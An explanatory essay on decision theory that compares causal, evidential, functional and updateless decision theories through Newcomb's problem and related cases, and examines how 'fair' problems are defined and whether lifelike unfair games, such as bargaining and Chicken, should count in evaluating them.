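# Does real-world unfairness in interacting agents justify excluding problems from decision-theory evaluation?

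## Judging decision theories by how well their followers do

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The specific rules proposed for making such choices are also called decision theories. Such a rule takes an agent's beliefs and values as input and returns the option the agent should choose. *Decision Theories*, a primer written for the forum LessWrong, compares this to a chess program, which takes the position on the board and returns a move.

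Defenders of competing decision theories often compare them by working out how well each theory's followers would do across a set of invented problems. A weakness of this method is that anyone can invent a problem in which a given theory does badly, for instance by adding a character who pays people to think in some other way. Theorists tend to call such problems unfair and exclude them from the comparison. But people and programs that deal with one another sometimes do respond to how the other party thinks, and in those cases a poor result on an "unfair" problem may indicate that the theory's followers will do badly in practice.

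### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Most of the competing rules are based on expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $50 and a 90% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $5. People do not always value money in proportion to its amount, so theorists usually work with utility, a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, let dollars stand for utility, which keeps the sums simple.

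The theories use the same multiplying and adding but differ in which probabilities go into the sum. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is open and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time forecast the agent's choice. Before leaving, she put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty.

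| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B. If *q* is the probability that the box is full, taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes. Comparing the options within each column of the table gives the same result without probabilities, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. An option that does better in every possible state of the world dominates the alternative, and it seems perverse to turn it down. A friend who could see inside box B would advise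 taking both boxes whether it was full or empty.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected value given that the agent chooses it. The agent's own choice is strong evidence about the forecast. Given that she one-boxes, the chance that box B is full is 99%; given that she two-boxes, it is 1%. (This takes the predictor to be equally accurate about both sorts of people.) The expected values are:

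- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT therefore leaves the $1,000 where it is.

Functional decision theory (FDT) leads to the same choice for a different reason. Its followers choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's answer, but if both work properly they will agree on any sum. To be as reliable as she is, the predictor must have something like a working model of the agent, and that model is related to the agent as one calculator is to the other. So a follower of FDT considers only two situations: one-boxing with a 99% chance that the box is full, and two-boxing with a 99% chance that it is empty. *Cheating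 Death in Damascus*, a later article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, contrasts FDT with CDT by what the agent holds fixed. CDT counts only effects that run through the physical dynamics of the universe, whereas in FDT every instance of the agent's algorithm varies together.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy specifies what the agent would do in each situation it might observe. In the ordinary version of the problem, the agent sees nothing informative before choosing, so the best policy is to one-box. Being updateless makes a difference when box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing the million. A follower of UDT who sees the million still leaves the $1,000, because people with that policy are the ones who tend to find box B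 full.

### Scoring by winnings

The two expected values above are also forecasts of average winnings across groups of people. If 100 one-boxers face the problem, on average 99 leave with $1,000,000 and one leaves with nothing, for an average of $990,000 each. If 100 two-boxers face it, on average 99 leave with $1,000 and one, whom the predictor misjudged, leaves with $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000 each. One-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the averages are $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers.

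Yudkowsky and Soares use figures of this kind to measure the theories themselves. They call the measure "utility achieved", meaning the utility agents would be expected to attain, on average, if they faced a problem repeatedly. Its appeal is that a decision theory is supposed to help an agent get what it values, and this measure seems to check that directly. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a LessWrong essay, gives both the old taunt to two-boxers, "why ain'cha rich?", and the usual answer, that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational dispositions and that by the time the agent faces the boxes it is too late to acquire one.

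So the two-boxer accepts the arithmetic but denies that it measures rationality. In a discussion titled *Why one-box?*, a defender of two-boxing proposes crediting a decision only with the winnings it causes. By that standard, two-boxing always wins by exactly $1,000, and the million is credited to the agent's character or to her luck in how she was predicted. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes a similar view of the version with transparent boxes. He holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice there, while granting that most people who do so get $1,000 and almost all who irrationally take one box get a million.

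This dispute is about whether to score the agent or the act, which calculation can't settle. Even a follower of CDT should see one reason to score the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would eagerly accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the predictor made its forecast, since the commitment would then cause the million to appear. So by her own theory, being an agent who one-boxes is very valuable, and it is reasonable to want a decision theory that produces such an agent without special arrangements. This makes it hard to dismiss followers' winnings as irrelevant, though it doesn't prove that one-boxing is right once the boxes are on the table.

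Even if followers' winnings are some evidence for a theory, one problem is too few to rank theories by, as a second well-known case shows. In the smoking lesion problem, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, smoking does no harm. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. In the standard formulation, a follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up $1,000 without lowering her risk of cancer, although some refined versions of EDT avoid this result. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke.

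On average, then, CDT's followers end up with $979,000 less than EDT's in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 more in the smoking lesion problem, so which theory does better depends on which problems we score them on. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT does well on both, which is a large part of their case for it, but that claim too is about a chosen list of problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is always possible to construct problems that reward bad decision theories. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, together with a predictor who rewards agents who follow the rule and punishes everyone else. If that problem counts in the rule's favor, defenders of any other theory can invent a predictor that rewards theirs, and the comparison would depend on who invented the most predictors. Some limit on which problems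 count therefore seems necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares propose counting only fair problems, which may reward or punish agents for predictions about what they will do, but not directly for the decision procedure they use. A convinced two-boxer may well want to draw the line so that Newcomb's problem counts as unfair. In a comment on *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (2019), a LessWrong post by the user jaek, another user, Vaniver, called where to draw this line one of his biggest open questions in decision theory.

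### An exchange about a "fair" problem

The question came up most directly when LessWrong contributor Chris_Leong asked, "Is Agent Simulates Predictor a 'fair' problem?" Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute more than the predictor and can simulate her. LessWrong's page on the problem lists his post among several others. The exchange probably dates from January 2019, because in it Chris_Leong mentions a draft that touches on fairness towards the end, which fits *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a post he published on 30 January 2019.

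He was puzzled because Yudkowsky and Soares had defended Newcomb's problem on the ground that the predictor responds only to the agent's decision. This defence seems to fail in Agent Simulates Predictor, because whether the predictor can forecast the agent at all depends on how complex the agent's algorithm is. He wrote that whether the problem is worth considering is a separate question, because life is often unfair and people have to deal with it as best they can. He used "fair problem" to mean, roughly, a member of some class in which it should be possible to achieve the best result on every problem.

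Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, replied with a different test, by which a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem. He thought this one did, because it distils something about bargaining. As an example, he quoted another writer's description of a bargaining game in which the player with superior predictive power gets less. At the end of the quoted passage, that writer complains that it seems unsatisfactory for greater predictive power to harm an agent.

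Chris_Leong accepted neither Wei Dai's test nor the complaint in the quoted passage. He answered that the real world can be unfair, so finding a problem there does not make it fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. He saw being harmed by one's own powers as simply what happens among other agents, since in some games a player who exceeds a certain level of rationality gives the others a reason to remove him. He gave no example of such a game, but the possibility is enough for his argument. If others act on how capable an agent is before it has done anything, then the outcome depends on more than the agent's choices, and the world contains problems that are unfair by his definition.

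So far, the two had been disagreeing partly about a word. Wei Dai then asked why anyone should define a class of fair problems that excludes Agent Simulates Predictor. He wrote that the problem does not look impossible to solve, meaning that one might find a decision theory that handles it well without doing worse on other problems. He allowed that such classes may help describe the technical properties of a particular theory. The only other motive he could think of was to justify not solving certain problems, and he did not think that made sense in this case.

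Chris_Leong had the opposite intuition, that doing well on such problems would mean doing poorly on others. Wei Dai replied that even if this were so, the sensible aim would be to find the decision theory with the best trade-offs over the problems that people or their AI systems can expect to face. Chris_Leong defended studying classes of fair problems, saying that thinking about one class had led to CDT and thinking about another had led to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. He saw that work as separate from building practical algorithms that cope with unfairness, and thought both produced insight.

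Neither of them established whether Agent Simulates Predictor can be solved without doing worse on other problems. Each offered an intuition, and Wei Dai also sketched an argument for his. Chris_Leong also moved the boundary he had first drawn between fair and unfair problems. In the post of 30 January he was willing to call some problems fair "in a limited sense" even though their payoffs depend on how long a program runs, provided that one can write a program that picks the best option.

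### What it means to set a problem aside

Much of the disagreement is about what follows from classifying a problem as unfair. Setting a problem aside can mean labelling it unfair, not counting losses on it against a decision theory, or not trying to solve it.

Suppose the predictor who favours the alphabet pays $1,000,000 to followers of the alphabetical rule and nothing to anyone else. A follower of FDT who meets her gets nothing. The label "unfair" describes how this problem's payoffs work, and it is correct whether the predictor is hypothetical or real.

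Whether the loss should count depends on what the score is for. The missing million is little help in judging which option the agent should have picked, because no option open to a follower of FDT would have earned it. But someone choosing a program to send out among many such predictors should count the loss in full, because the predictors' unfairness doesn't make it any smaller.

Whether to look for a remedy is a separate question from whether to count the loss. An engineer might count the loss but leave it alone because any fix would lose more on other problems than it gained on this one. A theorist might exclude the loss from the score and keep studying the problem to learn from it. Chris_Leong's position was close to the theorist's. He doubted that Agent Simulates Predictor was a fair problem, but still thought that people must deal with unfairness as best they can. Wei Dai is suspicious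 of anyone who calls a problem unfair and then treats that as permission to stop working on it.

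## What makes a decision problem fair

Excluding unfair problems requires a way of telling which problems are unfair. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, starts from a case meant to show why some limit is necessary. A superintelligence puts two boxes in front of a mother, box A with $1,000 and box B with $2,000, and threatens to kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks by alphabetical order. Taking box A in order to save the child doesn't help, because the superintelligence reads the mother's thoughts and wants her to alphabetize without considering the consequences. A human parent might well be unable to do this, but a program able to rewrite its own code could add an exception for this one occasion, and it would be right to do so. Yudkowsky does not think this counts against weighing consequences in general. So a decision procedure isn't necessarily bad just because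 an agent using it would gladly swap it for another.

He first defines a fair problem as one where he thinks doing worse than others reflects badly on an agent's rationality. The agent must also do worse systematically and be able to foresee it. This definition won't settle many arguments, since people who disagree about whether two-boxers are irrational will also disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is fair. The extra conditions can also be met in cases where nobody would blame the agent. In his variant of the smoking lesion problem, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum protects them a little. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A carrier who chews gum knows she will do far worse than a non-carrier who abstains, but she has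 still chosen well.

A fairness test would be more useful if people could apply it before agreeing on who is rational. Yudkowsky provides one by basing fairness on what the payoffs depend on.

### Payoffs that depend only on acts or choices

In an action-determined problem, the only facts about the agent that affect the payoffs are the acts it has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, the only such facts are the choices it makes or would make in the decisions it faces.

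Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. Suppose the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty at 7 a.m., and the agent chooses at 8 a.m. She hasn't acted yet at 7 a.m., so the problem isn't action-determined. It is decision-determined because the box's contents and her choice both depend only on whether she is someone who takes one box or two, and not on her name, age, genes or manner of reasoning. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because an act the agent has performed is also the choice she makes in that decision.

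Neither definition allows payoffs to depend on the agent's algorithm, the procedure that produces its choices. Yudkowsky points out that decision theorists take this for granted whenever they write a payoff table with a row for each choice. They would be outraged if a colleague tried to prove that "Q-theory" is more rational than CDT by writing a table with a row for each theory's followers, giving $1,000,000 to those who follow Q-theory and $1,000 to those who follow CDT.

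By this standard, Newcomb's problem was not quite fair as Nozick first described it. In a footnote, he specified that the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who one-boxes because the coin came up heads therefore does worse than someone who one-boxes after thinking about it. Yudkowsky drops this detail and assumes that the predictor is equally reliable whatever procedure the agent uses. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined only under that assumption, which Chris_Leong found missing in Agent Simulates Predictor.

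Strictly applied, the definition also excludes the gum problem and the smoking lesion problem, because a gene or a lesion is a property of the agent that isn't a choice. This is a little awkward, since EDT's poor result in the smoking lesion problem is part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for FDT. One could include the problem by treating the lesion as a chance event in the agent's surroundings, like the weather, but then someone has to decide which facts about a person's body belong to her surroundings.

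### Why a record of results is not enough

It may seem that we could check for fairness by looking at results. If everyone who made the same choice got the same payoff, surely only the choice mattered. Yudkowsky uses an example with two vaccines to show that this is wrong. Nearly everyone has taken vaccine A, and all of them were sick for a week. A few people took vaccine B, and all of them were sick for a month. But how long a person is sick also depends on her genotype:

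| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype GA | Sick for a week | Sick for a month |
| Genotype GB | Sick for a week | Sick for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who tried vaccine B had genotype GA, so the record looks the same as it would if genotype made no difference. Now suppose everyone learns the full facts, including their own genotype. Taking vaccine A is then right for people with genotype GA and foolish for people with genotype GB, even though people in both groups who take it are sick for a week.

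For this reason, Yudkowsky applies his test to a problem's mechanism, meaning the method for working out what each agent gets. This method may use chance, but no step may use any fact about the agent other than her choices. Suppose the predictor puts the million in box B only 90% of the time for people who are going to one-box. Some one-boxers will then leave with nothing while others get the million, but the problem is still decision-determined because all one-boxers had the same 90% chance.

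A table comparing decision theories by average winnings is a record like the one in the vaccine example. We can't tell from the averages alone whether one theory's followers did better because of what they chose or because of something else they had in common. To find out, we need to know how the problem works.

### What the optimality claims amount to

Yudkowsky claims that no agent can outperform a follower of CDT on action-determined problems. For decision-determined problems, he imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows exactly how the problem works. If *d* is a way of choosing and *V*(*d*) is what agents who choose that way can expect to get, Gloria finds the *d* with the highest *V*(*d*) and chooses accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, *V* is much higher for one-boxing than for two-boxing, so Gloria takes one box. She doesn't need to believe that her choice retroactively causes the box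 to be filled. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and looks for the highest *V*(*d*). According to Yudkowsky, no agent can systematically do better than Gloria on a decision-determined problem.

Part of that claim is true by definition. In a decision-determined problem, *V* is the same for everyone, so nobody can expect to get more than its highest value. The rest, that Gloria actually gets this value, follows from Yudkowsky's assumptions that she knows *V*, can find its maximum and can make the corresponding choice. This doesn't show that anyone could write down a decision theory whose followers would behave like Gloria. Yudkowsky is open about this. He leaves it to the reader to judge whether Gloria is rational, and uses her as a target that his own theory should match on decision-determined problems when the agent has full knowledge of them.

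Similarly, if payoffs depend only on acts already performed, someone who compares the causal effects of her options considers everything relevant, provided that her beliefs are accurate. So do followers of the rival theories. When nothing else about the agent affects the payoff, an act is good news only because of what it causes, so EDT leads to the same choices as CDT, and Gloria makes those choices too. CDT's success on action-determined problems is therefore no reason to prefer it. The comparison does show why CDT's followers lose on other problems. In Newcomb's problem, they treat the forecast as a fixed background fact, much like a gene, although it depends on the choice they are trying to make.

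None of this settles which class of problems to score theories on. A defender of CDT can say that it is fair to hold agents responsible only for what they have done, not for what someone else thinks they will do. Yudkowsky grants that this sounds fair. Others have proposed that a comparison is fair only if both agents had the same opportunities.

### Which choices count

The phrase "the decisions it faces" limits what payoffs can depend on. Yudkowsky allows only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point in the problem. Without this restriction, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who *would* two-box in Newcomb's problem, without ever presenting them with the boxes, and the payment would still depend only on a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares use this mind reader to show how one can doom the followers of any theory, including FDT.

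However, it is unclear whether Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes meets this restriction. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million, and leaves box B empty if she would take both boxes. An agent who would take both therefore never faces the decision that was forecast, so on a strict reading the problem isn't decision-determined. One could reply that the decision is what to do in front of the boxes, whatever they contain, and everyone faces that. Yudkowsky takes the problem seriously, arguing that any agent able to modify itself beforehand would become one that leaves the $1,000.

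Yudkowsky and Soares give a looser definition, calling a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. The words "at hand" rule out the mind reader. The earlier definition had no condition about beliefs. Adding one is sensible, because an agent who is badly mistaken about the predictor's reliability may lose money through no fault of her decision theory. They describe their definition as informal, and say that FDT may match or beat all its rivals on fair problems *if* someone can formalize fairness satisfactorily.

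Arbital's *Fair problem class*, an entry on a website of technical explanations, calls a class of problems fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithm. In its example of a fair problem, someone pays $10 to any agent that chooses X and nothing to any agent that chooses Y. This is fair because the agent's reasons for choosing don't affect its payoff. In its example of an unfair problem, the $10 goes only to an agent that chooses X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, so an agent that chooses X because it wants money gets nothing. This is unfair because two agents can make the same choice and get different payoffs.

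The word "directly" is necessary because everything an agent does ultimately depends on its algorithm. A predictor may study an agent's code in any detail if she uses it only to forecast what the agent will do. The word "policies" includes the transparent boxes, since a policy covers what an agent would do on seeing a full box B, whether or not it ever sees one. But the entry has no equivalent of "at hand", so the mind reader who rewards would-be two-boxers arguably counts as fair, because she is also responding to what people would do.

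### A game that Fiona always loses

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a difficulty for their own definition in a footnote. In their example, Fiona follows FDT, Carl follows CDT and Eve follows EDT. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes any player who takes the same action as the copy, regardless of how the player reasons. Carl and Eve might win this game, but Fiona always loses because she and her copy reason identically.

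This seems unfair to Fiona, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. They suggest comparing her result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl". That works here because the matching game is obvious. They don't know of any principled way to find a match for other problems, and they don't know whether every problem has a match.

A version of the game also causes trouble for Gloria. Imagine a red button and a green button. A copy of Gloria presses one of them, and then any player, whether Gloria or someone else, gets $100 for pressing the other button and nothing for pressing the same one. If Gloria knew which button paid $100, she would press it. But her copy, knowing the same things, would have pressed it too, and then it would pay nothing. So Gloria can't know what each button pays and also choose the better one. No player can win more than $100, still, but the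 assumption that Gloria has full knowledge fails. That assumption was never part of the definition of a decision-determined problem.

One possible reply is that when Fiona is the player, the copy's action is a fact about her, so the payoffs depend on more than her own act. When Carl is the player, the copy is only part of the environment. A payoff rule that uses an extra fact about one player but not about another hardly treats them alike, which was the purpose of these definitions.

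### Three formal classes

Phrases like "behavior in the dilemma at hand" matter less if we can specify a class of problems mathematically. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) does this with extensive-form games, a standard tool from game theory. In reply to Chris_Leong's question about fairness, cousin_it listed these single player games as one of three classes of fair problems he had defined for UDT, and added that the three are basically equivalent.

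A single-player extensive-form game is a tree. Play begins at the root and follows one branch at a time to a leaf, which has a number for how good that outcome is. At some forks the branch is random, with stated probabilities, and at the others the player picks it. The player's forks fall into groups called information sets. She knows which information set she is in, but can't tell which of its forks she is at, so she must use the same rule at all of them. The rule may be random, such as "go left with probability 0.3", with a fresh draw at each fork. The solution is the set of rules with the highest expected value for the game as a whole.

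Newcomb's problem fits into this scheme if the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent. The simulated agent's choice and the real agent's choice are then two forks in the same information set, because the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she one-boxes with probability *p* at each fork, her expected winnings are $1,000 + $999,000 × *p*, so she should one-box for certain. With transparent boxes, the forks where she sees a full box B form one information set, and the fork where she sees an empty one forms another. Discussing a related problem, cousin_it acknowledges that some people find it confusing to treat a simulation's choice as one of the player's own.

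Such a tree cannot represent a payoff that depends on the agent's algorithm, because its branches stand only for choices and chance events. Two agents who follow the same rules therefore have the same chance of reaching each leaf, even if their algorithms differ. We could draw one tree for alphabetizers and another with lower payoffs for everybody else, but then the two groups would be playing different games. "Act differently from Fiona" also splits into two games. In Carl's tree, the copy's action is a fixed part of the setting, while in Fiona's tree, the copy's choice and her own are two forks in one information set, so any rule without randomness makes her lose.

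Randomness would help her, which raises the question of what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the problem. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on the post, described a predictor that simulates an agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent *not* to pick. A deterministic program can never win the dollar, while a program that can toss a coin wins half the time. cousin_it assumes that players can always randomize, but agreed that the model could drop this assumption. Whether a real agent can toss a coin depends on its equipment, so a difference in equipment can decide who wins.

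In another of the three classes, a computer program takes the place of the tree. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post by the same writer based on an idea that he developed with Vladimir Nesov, treats the whole world of a problem as a program and the agent as a part of it. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to fill the boxes and again to pay out the winnings. The agent can read the code of the world and of itself. Both can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses the oracle to find out whether statements have proofs in some system of axioms, such as the usual ones for arithmetic. It then goes through three steps:

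1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. For each action, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this action, the payoff is *u*". If it finds none for some action, it gives up. The post's instruction at this point is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest *u*.

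The first step keeps the agent from relying on misleading proofs about payoffs. In logic, "if I one-box, I get $42" is automatically true if I don't one-box. An agent that could prove it wouldn't one-box could therefore also prove that one-boxing pays $42, and might turn down the $1,000,000 as a result. With the first step, the agent would take any action it proved it wouldn't take, so sound axioms never yield such a proof. That leaves the genuine payoffs, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, which follow from the world program's code without using the agent's code.

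In this setting, payoffs can depend directly on the agent's algorithm unless the worlds are restricted. One program can usually read another, so someone could write a world that inspects the agent's code and rewards only alphabetizers. In the post's examples, the world only runs the agent and uses its answer. In any world that does only this, two agents that give the same answers get the same payoff.

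"Unfair" is also used here for more than problems that punish agents for how they think. One commenter on the post describes fair problems as those where easy proofs about payoffs exist, and calls both Agent Simulates Predictor and the non-symmetric prisoner's dilemma "slightly unfair". In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The game may be non-symmetric just because the players have different payoffs, and neither player need care how the other thinks. The commenter calls these problems unfair because the method can't yet handle them well, and this usage encourages the suspicion that theorists tailor their definitions to their theories.

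The remaining class uses provability logic, in which the symbol □ means "it is provable that". *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn programs with an oracle into formulas of this logic. Take a world that pays 10 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 otherwise. Let *A* mean "the agent takes action 1" and *U* mean "the world pays 10". The agent takes action 1 exactly when it is provable that doing so leads to a payoff of 10, and the world pays 10 exactly when the agent takes action 1:

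*A* ↔ □(*A* → *U*)

*U* ↔ *A*

Since *U* and *A* are equivalent, we can replace *U* with *A* in the first line, which gives *A* ↔ □(*A* → *A*). "If *A*, then *A*" is trivially provable, so *A* is true, and the agent takes action 1 and gets its 10. The formula for the world contains letters for the agent's actions but none for its source code or its reasons, so we can't write down a reward for being an alphabetizer.

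The formulas also let us state an optimality claim as a theorem. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* deals with provably extensional problems, where one can prove that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. On any such problem, a version of UDT does at least as well as any rival theory that one can write in the same logic, provided that UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival would do and what it would get. Gloria's full knowledge of the problem served the same purpose. In both cases the agent does best only if it can find out what the best result is and how to get it, and a problem can be fair without making this possible.

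Actual computers have no halting oracles, and cousin_it told Chris_Leong that he had been unable to define a class of fair problems for ordinary programs. Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of his three classes. It depends on what each party has enough computing power to work out, which the trees don't represent. Another reply in that exchange pointed to notions of fairness based on long sequences of repeated problems, which cover it.

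### Two other uses of "fair"

All the definitions so far concern what the payoffs depend on, whereas Wei Dai's test counts a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem. His test can give the opposite answer to theirs. For example, an employer who hires only people who reason aloud in a style she likes is part of the real world, but her offers depend on more than what the candidates would do in the job.

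Even the standard lifelike example of a prediction problem fails the strict test. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and rescues him only if she believes his promise to pay her once they reach town. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that forecasts of people's choices matter in ordinary life, but he concedes that the realistic version is not purely decision-determined. Some people may blush more readily than others because of how they reason, and some wrongly believe that they will keep their word, so the driver's judgment doesn't depend only on whether the traveller will pay. He calls such problems "decision-contaminated" and says that Gloria would have to answer "not applicable". If we scored theories only on strictly decision-determined problems, we would have to exclude the realistic version of the hitchhiker problem.

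Another participant in the exchange with Chris_Leong called problems "unfair" if they involve physically impossible predictors, such as perfect ones. By that standard, a person who makes arbitrary demands is fairer than a perfect predictor, because such people exist. This is a reasonable objection to some thought experiments, but not to Newcomb's problem, which works with an imperfect predictor. Physical possibility also doesn't determine whether payoffs depend on the agent's algorithm, since a perfect predictor may respond only to choices and an ordinary person may pay only alphabetizers.

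The table sorts five problems by the definitions of fairness that concern payoffs. The plain bet is the offer of $10 for choosing X, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem is equally reliable for everyone.

| Problem | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? | Fair by Yudkowsky and Soares' wording? | Fair by Arbital's wording? | Fits the three formal classes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
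| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb | No | Doubtful: some agents never see a full box B | Yes, if "behavior" includes what the agent would do on seeing one | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabetizer's reward | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Act differently from Fiona" | Yes, if the copy counts as part of the setting | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, though they find it intuitively unfair | Yes | Only with a separate version for Fiona |

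## Games in which greater rationality or foresight is a disadvantage

Unlike the predictors in these problems, who have nothing at stake, someone who bargains with an agent or drives towards one on a narrow road stands to gain or lose a great deal, so she will use whatever she knows about how the agent chooses. She may benefit from the agent's foresight or good sense without wanting to punish either.

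### Bargaining with a better predictor

Wei Dai quoted Soares and Fallenstein's description of a bargaining game, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), when he defended Agent Simulates Predictor. They credit the game to another writer, although Wei Dai believed he had come up with it himself.

In this demand game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

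One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows UDT and can simulate him completely. The human doesn't fully understand UDT, but he has heard that it makes for a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since $1 is better than nothing. He writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent writes 1 and gets $1.

If the agent foresees the number *n*, its best reply is 10 − *n*, so the human can get any amount up to $9 by writing that number. If he writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it does, so he can't count on the agent to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein compare his position to that of a player who moves first.

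A follower of UDT ends up here because it works out the human's 9 by reasoning and then treats the number as settled, like the answer to a sum. UDT tells agents to keep to the policy that looked best before they observed anything, but that doesn't prevent this outcome, because the agent never observes the 9.

Now suppose the human knows that the agent will answer 5 whatever it foresees. Writing 9 would get him nothing, so his best number is 5, and both players get $5. The agent ignores its foresight and earns five times as much as before. It did badly before because the human could rely on it to give the best reply to any forecast, not because of foresight alone.

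A fixed answer of 5 helps only if the human knows about it and adjusts. Suppose a fraction *p* of humans adjust, and the rest write 9 regardless. Answering 5 earns the agent $5 × *p* on average. Giving way to everyone earns $1, because every human then writes 9. The fixed answer is therefore better if more than a fifth of humans adjust.

The agent could also toss a coin whenever it foresees a number from 6 to 9, giving way on heads and writing 5 on tails. A human who demands $9 would then get $4.50 on average, less than the $5 he could have had by writing 5. The agent would still average 50 cents against people who write 9 regardless.

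*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) discusses a general policy of this kind, which is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that it works only if the other party also adopts it or chooses a demand in response to it. The agent ignores the human's demand for $9 to avoid being exploitable, and the human may ignore the agent's demand for $5 for the same reason, so that neither gets anything. This is a good objection to treating the policy as a complete solution, but the agent risks only $1 by holding out and may gain $4.

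### Chicken and the advantage of being bound

Holding out is much riskier in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Go straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability *s*, swerving is worth −*s* and going straight is worth 1 − 11*s*. Going straight is therefore better only when *s* is below 10%.

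Suppose one driver, Ann, always responds sensibly to what she sees, and the other, Bob, knows this. Bob pulls off his steering wheel and holds it up. Ann can now choose only between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so she swerves, and Bob gets +1. If Ann had been short-sighted, or too angry to care about crashing, this move would likely have got Bob killed, and he would have had much less reason to try it.

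The economist Thomas Schelling made such tactics central to bargaining theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes drivers who threaten one another over the right of way by making themselves unable to yield. He argues that being "inalienably and manifestly rational" is not always an advantage in a conflict. Complete information, a working line of communication, or full control of one's own actions and assets can hurt a person under threat, particularly if he can't hide that he has them. Someone facing extortion might benefit from having his assets legally impounded, or even from breaking the hand he uses to sign checks. Schelling sees the same logic in an old English law that made it a serious crime to buy off pirates, and in the secret ballot, which protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted.

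Schelling uses these examples to illustrate an argument, not to measure how often the tactic succeeds. He says that his report of patients in mental hospitals, who seem to cultivate attitudes that make them hard to threaten, is second-hand. But the argument has held up well among game theorists. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten crediting Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

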